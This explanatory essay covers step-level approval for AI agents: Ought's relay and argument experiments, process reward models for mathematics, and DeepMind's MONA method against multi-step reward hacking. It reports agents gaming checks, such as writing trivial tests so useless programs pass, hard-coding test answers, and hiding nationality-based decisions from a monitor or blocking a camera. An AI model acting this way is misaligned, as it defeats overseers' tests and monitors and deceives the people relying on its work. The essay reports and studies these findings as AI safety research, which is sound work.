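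Spelling things out can also take an enormous number of steps. The talk suggests finding a sentence's meaning without relying on anyone's feel for the language by starting from the meanings of all possible pairs of phrases within it. Ought planned to have a machine-learning model imitate the results of such computations with less computation than running them in full. But the model's internal steps are again unlabelled, so a reviewer can check its answers but not how it reached them.

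One encouraging result comes from a very simple domain. In a progress update, Ought (2018) described software that recorded how a person evaluated two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and reused the recorded actions. After those two examples, it could evaluate every later expression without help. Its developer then checked what it had learned by reading it as code. This probably worked largely because of pointers, since an action that never looks at the details of an expression applies equally well to the next one. However, expressions in a formal language are among the easiest things to label.

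An agent can also use ordinary words as a private code. If it is trained on final results, it might learn to write "about 3" when the list has a duplicate and "3" when it doesn't, because its later steps do better with the hint. A reviewer would approve either note. If training scores each step only on what the words ordinarily mean, the agent gains nothing from a private code, so readable memory and step-by-step scoring depend on each other.

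A computation can fail even if every step is sound and honest. Ought's taxonomy raises the possibility that no step looks like a mistake on its own, and that only someone with an overall view could notice why the whole fails. It proposes a command that lets a worker inspect the whole tree of questions and answers, but adds that reasoning about a large computation in small pieces may be as hard as the original problem.

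### Programming in ten-minute turns

Researchers can test whether people can make progress from written notes alone. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need some code. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed a shared document and the code to somebody who had never worked on that problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

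The players started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours. That averages 72 minutes per problem, enough for one person to solve many of them. But the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 problems had more than five players. The researchers didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, so they concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

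The longest chain had 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, and a one-line bug remained at the end. The line set an entry in a *bitmask*, a row of true-or-false values, to "false" when it should have been "true". The puzzle was about numbers that contain every digit, so the bitmask presumably recorded which digits had already appeared. The entry poses the same problem as Christiano's memory cell. Whether "false" is right depends on how the rest of the program uses that entry, and a newcomer couldn't read the rest in ten minutes. With a comment such as "entry *d* is true once the digit *d* has appeared", a player could have checked the line by itself.

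One player wrote afterwards that some problems came with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and reading it took the whole turn. The player made the most progress when the notes named a self-contained task. One such task, writing a fast test for prime numbers, took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the full problem. In other rounds, players began marking which notes to read or skip, or spent their turns tidying the document for the next person.

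Relay tested a looser arrangement than Christiano had in mind, because players could write whatever they liked and nobody approved their steps. Still, it suggests what a useful note for an AI agent would contain. An agent that deletes the build directory could first write "build/ deleted on purpose, run `make` to recreate it" in the project's task file. If the agent completes half of its rebuilds, and someone who reads the note completes 40% of the rest, $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the deletion is worth 4 instead of 0. An approver can check that note without trusting the agent, but would have to look at the folder to check a note that reads "rebuild finished".

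### Judging one step of an argument

A later experiment more closely resembled approval. Ought (2020) wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Each step had to make sense by itself, as in the list example.

When participants had only the overall claim, with no argument broken into steps, they did no better than chance at judging whether it was true. With one or two layers of supporting steps, they did better than chance across a range of settings. For false claims, two layers made it more likely that somebody would find at least one faulty step.

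As with the household robots' plans, each additional step also gives a judge another chance to reject something sound. Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged limitations in the method. The participants were also judging finished arguments, so they did not have to guess whether the remaining steps would be taken.

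## Grading the steps of a mathematical solution

Ought's participants judged single steps of an argument about a film review. Researchers have since trained models to judge steps in a similar way, mostly in mathematics, where a language model writes out its solution line by line and a program can check the final answer. A *process reward model* scores each step, given the problem and the solution so far, while an *outcome reward model* gives one score to the finished solution.

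A grader often has to score a step in a solution, such as "so 5x = 6x − 14", before the next step exists. Someone approving a file deletion is in a similar position, though with more at stake. The meaning of the score depends on how the researchers labelled the steps they trained the grader on.

### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions by a model built on GPT-4. They labelled a step *neutral* if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, *positive* if it also made progress towards the solution, and *negative* otherwise.

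A grader can check whether a step is correct without predicting what comes later, since the line about 5x either follows from the line above it or doesn't. Progress is harder to judge. In an early phase, the solution grew one approved step at a time, and it often got stuck in "endless sequences" of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made almost no progress. The researchers switched to labelling complete solutions, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

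Stopping there also avoids having to judge later steps that reason correctly from a wrong result. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models find errors, gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when it should be 3, then does valid algebra with the 2. Whether those later lines are correct is debatable.

Some definitions of an error do consider the steps that could follow. *AutoPRM* (2024) takes one from earlier work by Uesato and colleagues, who counted a step as a significant error if it was incorrect or if it made the right solution unreachable without revising that step. Under this definition, a true statement that leads to a dead end is an error, so the grader has to judge the best way the solution could continue.

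Lightman and colleagues' grader multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct and picked the solution with the highest product. It chose a right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exam questions it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model. These scores are dated, but the explanation for the gap still holds. Step labels show where a solution went wrong, which an outcome reward model has to infer from the wrong final answer.

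### Labels from continuations

Paying people to label steps is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a program that works like this:

1. It takes a solution up to and including the step it has to label.
2. A language model finishes the solution from there eight times.
3. The program compares each final answer with the known one.
4. The *soft label* is the share of attempts that came out right. The *hard label* is 1 if any attempt did and 0 otherwise.

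The soft label estimates the step's average value over the continuations of the model that finishes the solution. The hard label is closer to the step's value under the best continuation, because one success is enough to make it 1. If each of the eight attempts succeeds with probability $q$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-q)^8$. That is 57% for a model that succeeds one time in ten, and 90% for one that succeeds one time in four.

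Hard labels from four attempts agreed with a person's labels on 86% of 160 steps from grade-school problems. Further attempts lowered the agreement, which Wang and colleagues attribute to false positives. Under the formula, each extra attempt gives a wrong step another chance to be marked correct by luck.

They also used the grader's scores as rewards in training. This raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. These figures, too, are only of historical interest.

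### One step and two models

Suppose two models each solve a problem in 4 of 8 attempts from the same partial solution. Then someone adds a step, and both try again.

| | Right before the step | Right after it | Change | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | −0.25 | 1 |

A step might convert a geometry problem to coordinates, which raises the success rate of a model that is reliable at long algebra and lowers it for one that isn't. This change in the success rate is the step's advantage, so the same step has a positive advantage for the first model and a negative one for the second. A person checking the step would give it the same verdict in both cases. The advantage differs because it depends on how well the model carries out the steps that follow, which is also why deleting the build directory is a good move for a reliable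 agent and a bad one for a careless agent.

Eight attempts are also very few. The change in each row has a standard error of about 0.23, so a step that made no difference could easily produce either result. With 100 attempts before and after the step, the standard error would fall to about 0.07.

Real models disagree in this way too. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models produce hard labels for the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The labels matched for only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. Some of the mismatches must be sampling noise, which would also appear if one model labelled everything twice. More attempts per step would reduce this noise, but labelling nearly a million steps with eight attempts each had already taken about 23,000 hours of GPU time.

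### Why a different model measures the progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change in the success rate, not the rate itself. In their example, a program searches through partial solutions and can keep only a few. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Ranking by success rate keeps the first step, even though it did harm, because it started from a stronger position.

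In training, they combine this progress with the ordinary reward for a right answer:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\mu$ is the model that measures progress, which they call the *prover*, and $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts. The obvious choice is to let the model measure its own progress, but then the bonus does nothing. With $\mu = \pi$, the expression becomes

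$$Q^{\pi} + \alpha(Q^{\pi} - V^{\pi}) = (1+\alpha)Q^{\pi} - \alpha V^{\pi}$$

$V^{\pi}$ is the same for every step the model could take from that position, so it doesn't affect how those steps compare. The rest is the ordinary reward, scaled up.

A very weak prover doesn't help either, because it fails before and after nearly every step. A very strong one succeeds before and after nearly every step, so its success rate also barely changes. One way to build provers of different strengths is to give the model $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them works. Suppose one step leaves a model with a 10% chance of success and another leaves it with 30%.

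| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover separates the two steps most clearly, and in the experiments it also guided a small Gemma model's search better than best of 2 or best of 32. For the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the model as its own prover. In reinforcement learning, adding the progress bonus raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points over rewarding final answers alone.

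The prover also has to benefit from roughly the same steps as the model in training. If model B were used to score model A's steps, the coordinates step would score −0.25, and training would make A less likely to take a step that helps it.

Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. If a step also got credit for all the progress after it, the changes would add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the prover's success rate before the step. That rate is the same whichever step the model takes, so the bonus would again add nothing, much as Ng and colleagues' potentials leave the best policy unchanged. Crediting only the step's own progress lets the bonus influence training, but removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A step that suits the prover could be favored over one that suits the model, and only the reward for right answers would counteract this.

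### When correct and useful steps differ

A line that restates the question is true but doesn't advance the solution. A strong prover succeeds equally often before and after it, so a reward based on the change in success rate would be zero, but a reward based on the success rate itself would be close to the maximum. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on the second kind of reward with strong provers, the models learned to produce only rephrasings of the question. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive. That is reasonable for choosing between finished solutions, since padding doesn't make an answer wrong, but it would be risky as a training reward because a model could earn it by padding.

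The opposite case is a wrong step that a later step corrects. If a model makes an arithmetic slip, notices it and gets the right answer, the slip gets a good continuation label. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven models with people's labels and found that they agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Wang and colleagues' much higher figure of 86% came from a small sample of easier problems. Xie and colleagues then had a language model look for continuations that had succeeded by correcting the step, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%, so self-correction explains only part of the mismatch.

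Continuations can also fail after a good step because the rest of the problem is too hard. Xie and colleagues don't try to repair the labels on such steps in the same way, since a later failure is no evidence about the earlier step.

Sometimes a wrong step reaches the right answer without anyone correcting it. Two errors cancel out, or the model guesses. For *ProcessBench*, people with doctoral-level mathematics checked solutions by twelve models and marked the earliest error. Among solutions with the right final answer, these shares contained at least one wrong step:

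| Problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 3.5% |
| Competition (MATH) | 18.8% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 32.2% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 51.8% |

The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages for current ones are probably lower. The percentages also don't measure luck alone, because missing justifications count as errors, and so do mistakes that the solution later corrects. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because too few of the experts agreed on where the first error was.

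A right answer is therefore weak evidence that each step was sound, and graders trained on right answers are poor at finding unsound steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same kind of grader on labels from different sources. They tested each grader on finding the first error in *ProcessBench* solutions and on picking the best of eight solutions.

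| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding errors (F1) | Right answer picked from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

F1 here combines how often a grader locates the error in a flawed solution with how often it accepts a correct one. People's labels did best at finding errors, with the fewest examples, and the Qwen team's continuation labels did best at picking answers. The second result is less impressive because the differences are small and a simple majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, more than any of these graders. The error test also uses the same definition as the human labels, which gives the grader trained on them (the last row) some advantage. But on the hard problems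 in OlympiadBench, the grader trained on Qwen's continuation labels accepted 41.3% of fully correct solutions, against 87.3% for the one trained on people's labels. Continuation labels that marked good steps as wrong because later attempts failed could explain this gap.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuation labels train a different kind of model, one that predicts future success, whereas a process reward model should judge the current step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote that the name "process reward model" is used for both. Setlur and colleagues would answer that a model may need trivial or even wrong steps to find an answer, so a reward that requires correct steps could hold it back. I think each position is right for a different purpose. A trainer who wants more right answers can reasonably reward progress, but a reader who relies on the argument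 needs each step to be correct.

Confusing the two kinds of score also leads to errors when the scores are combined. If five independent steps are each correct with probability 0.9, multiplying gives the probability that the whole solution is correct, about 0.59. But if the scores are success rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 after successive steps, their product is 0.23, even though the solution now has a 0.95 chance of succeeding. The last score already accounts for the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for graders trained on continuations, while products and minimums worked better for the others.

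### Reasoning that goes back

Stopping at the first error made sense when models rarely recovered from a mistake. Newer reasoning models write long solutions in which they abandon an approach, recheck a line or start again, so sound steps can follow a mistake. Yang and colleagues tested three existing graders on solutions that all reached the right answer. Some had no errors, and others contained errors that the model had corrected.

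| Grader | Judged correctly, no errors | Judged correctly, corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |

The test counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. Depending on how the step scores are combined, a grader could lose marks for noticing a real mistake in a solution that reaches the right answer, so the drop alone doesn't show that it judged the steps badly.

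Yang and colleagues wrote two rules for their own grader about the steps that follow a mistake. A step that builds on the mistake is also wrong, while a step that corrects it, or starts a new approach without errors, is right. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, applied the rules to produce the training labels, and human checkers accepted 96.3% of its judgements. The resulting grader reached an F1 of 0.828 on individual steps, compared with 0.768 for the best other grader, though o1 also helped label the test set.

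Under these rules, a grader can label each step from what comes before it. A slip is still marked wrong if the model later repairs it, and the repair gets its own credit. The main method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assumes that one bad step spoils a solution, but the paper also sketches another approach for models that backtrack. A judge would remove whatever the model has retracted and assess only the remaining argument, so a retracted slip would not count against the solution.

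How much this matters depends on how often models correct their mistakes by going back, and two studies suggest they do so less often than their long transcripts would lead one to expect. *First Try Matters* (2025) separates the reasoning that leads to a model's first candidate answer from everything after it. Training on examples rich in reflection improved accuracy by making the first answer right more often, not by teaching models to fix wrong ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that errors in the first step disproportionately affect the final answer in two families of reasoning models. Using a reward model to keep only promising first steps cut computation by up to 70% without losing accuracy. If early mistakes usually lead to a wrong final answer, continuation labels will still catch many of them.

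Trainers also have to decide how heavily to penalise an incorrect step in a solution that reaches the right answer. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) rewards the correct thoughts in such a solution and penalises the incorrect ones by the same amount, which grows with the model's success rate on that problem. A model that rarely solves the problem can therefore explore with little penalty, while one that solves it reliably is penalised more for each mistake.

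### Step grading in 2026

Step graders are still commonly used to choose among finished solutions. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) scores eight solutions and ranks each by its weakest step. Graders are also used to guide a solution as a model writes it. For this purpose, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score as the probability of a correct final answer given only the steps so far.

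Some researchers still treat progress as evidence of correctness. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges whether a step is correct by how much a reward model's score changes across it. If that method used success rates instead of those scores, it would label the coordinates step correct for model A and wrong for model B. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) finds that continuation scores have nearly the same overall distribution for correct and incorrect steps, and proposes a different measure.

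In reinforcement learning, step scores give a model feedback throughout a long solution, but the model can exploit a flawed grader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if the grader rewards plausible steps, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Some labels for proof steps now come from software. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, to train a grader for proofs written in ordinary language. These labels don't depend on any model's later attempts, so lucky successes and unlucky failures don't distort them. They show that a step is valid, though a valid step may not help complete the proof.

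Agents have no equivalent of Lean for most of what they do. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers have extended step grading to agents, where the correctness of a single action isn't clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. For the build directory, they could delete the folder in a copy of the project, let the agent continue eight times and count the rebuilds. Six successes would suggest that $p$ is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.6, but with so few attempts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.97. A hard label would be worse, because it would mark the deletion as good after a single rebuild in eight, and if $p$ were 1/8, the deletion would be worth −7.5. More attempts would make the estimate more precise, but an agent trained on it would still be learning from what happened after the step, which MONA forbids.

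## MONA: training an agent on approval of each step

MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", is a training method from Google DeepMind. An approver scores each step by predicting how useful it will be, without waiting to see its results, and training makes the step more or less likely based only on that step's score. An agent trained this way would probably have missed Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

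The researchers designed MONA to prevent some kinds of *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Developers usually fix reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. That only works if somebody can tell the behaviour is bad, and the researchers expect future AI systems to find strategies that people can't evaluate. So they wanted a training method that discourages bad strategies even if nobody recognises them as bad.

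MONA does this only for strategies that take more than one step. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an agent gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy with at least two necessary steps, none of which is enough by itself. Suppose an agent writes the tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests earn no extra reward by themselves, and a useless program would fail good tests but can get full marks on easy ones. Writing easy tests helps the agent only because of the program it writes next, just as deleting the build directory is useful only because of the rebuild.

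### Replacing the value with a prediction

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

which is the value of a step from the build directory example. The agent learns $V$ from what happens after its actions, so a reward at the end of a task can strengthen the first step. MONA leaves $V$ out and looks for the action with the highest

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

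Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the *foresight approval*, the approver's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Counting only the score for the present step is called *myopic optimisation*.

Deleting the build directory has an immediate reward of −10. An approver who expects the rebuild to succeed nine times in ten adds 18, for a total of 8. Leaving the directory alone scores 2, so training makes the deletion more likely. The agent gets a separate score for its next step, which is 20 for a completed rebuild and 0 for stopping. It therefore also learns to rebuild, but training never adds that 20 to the deletion's score. If the approver expected only half of the rebuilds to succeed, the deletion would score 0 and training would make it less likely, even if every rebuild then succeeded.

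An agent can still learn long plans this way, but the approver has to look ahead. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from the optimisation. They argue that this makes the agent more predictable, because training only encourages steps that somebody expected to be useful.

An agent can also outperform its approver. Suppose a cautious developer always leaves the broken folder alone, which is worth 2, although she would complete nine rebuilds in ten if it were deleted. If she scores each step by how well she would do from there, deleting the folder gets 8, and the agent learns to delete it. An agent that imitated her would never delete it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent perfectly optimised on scores of this kind earns at least as much reward as the person whose judgement the scores reflect.

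MONA provably finds the best possible policy if the approver's scores equal the value of each situation under that policy. But somebody would have to know those values already, as with an ideal potential.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

The paper's main theorem uses a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing with arrows from each decision to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training.

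Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each step by the rewards in all the later situations it affects, so the agent has an incentive to control those situations and rewards. MONA scores a step only by its immediate reward and the approval it receives. The agent therefore has an incentive to control its present situation and those two scores, but no later situation or reward.

MONA removes an agent's reason to write easy tests now so that a program can pass them later. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the agent could still gain by misleading a human rater into believing that a useless action will turn out well.

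The theorem also depends on the diagram having no arrow from later events to the approval, which means the approver scores a step without learning what happened afterward. If the approver watches the rest of the task before scoring the first step, the diagram needs that arrow and the incentive returns.

Training incentives also don't determine what an agent will do. A model might already have goals from earlier training and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA would not reward this, but Farquhar and colleagues say they can offer no guarantees.

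### Writing tests and then code

The researchers tested MONA in three settings they built to make multi-step reward hacking easy to produce and detect. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, solved short Python problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests meant to capture the problem, then wrote a program to pass them.

A frozen copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same scores. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the program's score.

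In the experiment, the test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score, so a hypothetical rating of 0.9 for the tests would count as 0.09.

| | Weighted score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Easy tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and favours easy tests. MONA compares 0.09 with 0.08 and favours thorough ones.

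The real agents behaved the same way. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. The agents with ordinary training earned more reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, which did badly on high-quality tests the agents hadn't written. The tests these agents did write were correct but trivial. For a problem about counting items in a list, for example, an agent might test only an empty list and then write a program that always returns zero.

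In their interview, Filan asked Lindner why MONA agents didn't write easy tests too. If easy tests scored as well as other tests, nothing in MONA would discourage them, and they are also the shortest. Lindner answered that the rating model was instructed to check correctness but probably also rated more comprehensive tests somewhat higher, much as a person would find it odd to see the same case ten times. The model being trained also didn't start out inclined to write trivial tests. The researchers never tried a rater that considered only correctness.

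MONA removed the reward for writing easy tests, but something else had to make the agent prefer good ones. In this experiment, the approver's slight preference for good tests may have been enough. Without it, the result would have depended on the agent's starting habits.

The researchers had also told Gemini in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was already so good at these problems that it would otherwise have had little left to learn. They think the prompt affected its learning in subtle ways, and nobody would build a real coding agent this way.

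### Loan decisions

In the second setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged made-up loan applications, again in two steps. It summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality.

The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

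$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Since the researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, they wanted a score of 0.4 and not a perfect one.

Farquhar and colleagues trained five agents with each method. With ordinary training, the agents scored well above 0.4, although the monitor almost never penalised them. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The agents' scores fell sharply, so nationality had been influencing their decisions without the monitor detecting it. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

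An approver can't see most steps of the hack in this task, so it tests MONA's purpose better than the coding task does. Anyone who read the ten easy tests there would have seen that they were poor. But in this task the monitor checked the summaries for nationality and missed it, so a stricter penalty based on the same monitor wouldn't have helped.

The experiment is weaker evidence that MONA agents plan well. Nobody rewarded the agents for putting useful facts in the summary, so Filan asked why the later decisions were any good. Lindner said that each application contained only five to ten relevant facts and the agent could make the summary as long as it liked, so it typically included them all. If applications were long and summaries had to be short, he would expect the decisions to get worse unless an approver also scored the summaries for relevance.

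### When the approval comes from trying it out

Predicting where a step will lead is hard, so an approver might prefer to try it and see what happens. For the loan decisions, the researchers tried this by giving the agent's summary to a frozen model, which accepted or rejected the application. They used the outcome, instead of the monitor's score, as the approval for the summary.

The hack came back in this setup, even though the frozen model doesn't change during training, the summary still gets only one score, and the agent can't cooperate with its own later self. Training no longer rewarded the agent for setting up its own next step, but it did reward the agent for setting up the frozen model's decision. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide according to nationality, because those decisions matched the biased data and earned a high score.

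Approval must therefore depend on whether a step seems good to the approver, not on what happens after it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues exclude several automatic methods of scoring steps, including the one in *Math-Shepherd*, which labels each step of a mathematical solution using continuations from that step.

The restriction applies to scores used to train the agent. A developer who only has to decide whether to allow a deletion can still count rebuilds in a copy of the project, because the agent doesn't learn from the result and so can't adapt to the trial.

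Some information about results may still be safe to use. In a discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, one of the researchers recommended showing the approver the immediate result of an action when an agent operates a computer. An approver who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link would then see the menu open and could give the click a lower score. The approver could also lower the score of the cleanup script that followed links into a developer's live files, since the files were missing as soon as it had run.

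### Blocking a camera

In the third setting, which has no language model, a simulated agent moves around a small grid that contains two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every other move. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

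Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, so it is worthwhile to the agent only if rewards several moves later count. The researchers could set the *optimisation horizon*, the number of moves ahead for which rewards counted in training, anywhere from one (MONA) to all 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning).

Approval was the calculated value of each situation for a policy that pushes in one box and stops. This policy gains nothing from a blocked camera because it never pushes in a second box. The MONA agent learned the intended behaviour, while agents with a longer horizon blocked the camera.

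The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With these errors, an agent that looked only one move ahead often failed to do the task at all. A longer horizon made up for this, but too long a horizon brought the hack back. Lindner told Filan he had expected the errors to do more harm, and recalled that a horizon of about five to fifteen moves still gave good results despite them.

Random errors are fairly harmless, though, because they are as likely to discourage a bad step as to encourage it. But a real approver would make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. An approver who always liked a tidy-looking grid might reward every push that happened to block the camera. Lindner agreed that such systematic errors could be a bigger problem, and said it was an open question whether they would lead an approver to reward preparations for a hack.

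Several further experiments in the same grid help explain why MONA works:

- With no approval at all, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. A bad approver can be worse than none.
- When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the horizon could be longer before the hack appeared. But designers usually won't know how many steps a hack needs.
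- When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop. An agent that had simply never discovered the trick would look just as well behaved, so this is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the agent from stumbling on the hack.

The last experiment used a neural network and a standard training algorithm. For comparison, ordinary training with the same algorithm led to the hack in two of three attempts. The third attempt earned much less reward.

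### How large a step should be

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In some runs of the coding task, the agent wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect and fix than ones spread over many steps.

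That argument depends on how much one step contains. If the agent had written its tests and its program in a single step, one score would have covered both, and MONA would have rewarded easy tests just as ordinary training did. Joining the deletion and the rebuild into one command made them easier to approve, because the approver could see both. But in training, a longer step also gives the agent more opportunity to earn a good score by unwanted means.

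Many tasks have a natural step, such as one reply in a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be the largest unit the approver can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage by itself. Lindner suggested to Filan that an agent might be scored on its approach after an hour of work on a research task, instead of on its result after a day. For a very capable agent, a safe step might be uncomfortably short.

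Designers can also keep the step short and lengthen the horizon. In *M-step myopia*, training counts the rewards for the next *M* steps and uses approval for everything after that. Unlike discounting, which makes later rewards fade gradually, this gives rewards beyond the horizon no direct influence. They can still have an indirect influence, because the agent's behaviour a few steps from now depends on rewards a few steps further on, and that behaviour affects the score of its present step.

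A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but not always. The researchers give an example with two paths, where the agent makes one choice at the start and collects three rewards. These numbers match the totals in their example:

| Path | First reward | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

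An agent that counts one reward chooses the upper path. An agent that counts two compares −9 with +9 and chooses the lower path, which is disastrous. An agent that counts all three chooses the upper path again. Chess programs that stopped searching in the middle of an exchange made the same kind of mistake as the agent that counts two.

This also explains why MONA can't rule out long hacks. Preparing a hack might score well for unrelated reasons, and the agent could then exploit it. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, which seems right as long as such coincidences are rare. Lindner said they found no assumptions they were happy with that would prove it.

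### Whose continuation the approver imagines

With foresight approval, the approver still has to work out what will follow the step, as with the build directory. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to do this, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the approver scores a step | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the approver would finish the task from there | Rejects good steps that the approver couldn't follow up |
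| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on, without watching it do so | Depends on the approver's judgement of the agent |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market | The forecaster may count the benefits of a hack without mentioning it |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | The agent can nudge the approver into completing a hack |
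| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | Rewards almost everything that ordinary training does |
| Lets the agent finish for real and scores the result | Is ordinary training |

Besides the expected and best continuations, the first row adds the one the approver would carry out. A developer who is very good at fixing builds would score the deletion highly even if this agent usually fails at the rebuild. The developer's skill would be a poor reason to allow the deletion today, but this is less of a problem in training, because the agent also gets a score for the rebuild and can learn to do it.

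The researchers expect the second row to often be the right choice, because judging a plan is easier than coming up with one. Lindner gave students' research proposals as an example. He often approves of proposals he wouldn't have thought of himself.

An agent trained with MONA will nearly always score lower on the training reward than one trained the ordinary way, because MONA doesn't try to maximise the total. This is a loss of capability if the reward is accurate, but when the reward is inaccurate, as in the three experiments, the lower-scoring agent can be the better one. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and suggested closer monitoring first.

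The MONA paper warns against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training, because the agent may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it, as it did in the loan experiment. The paper compares this to a weak dose of antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

### Ngo's objection

In 2020, before MONA existed, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training might not remove the incentives it seems to remove. An approver who scores a step by how good its predicted results look is doing the same thing as ordinary training, which uses real results. If the predicted result would fool the approver, the step gets a high score.

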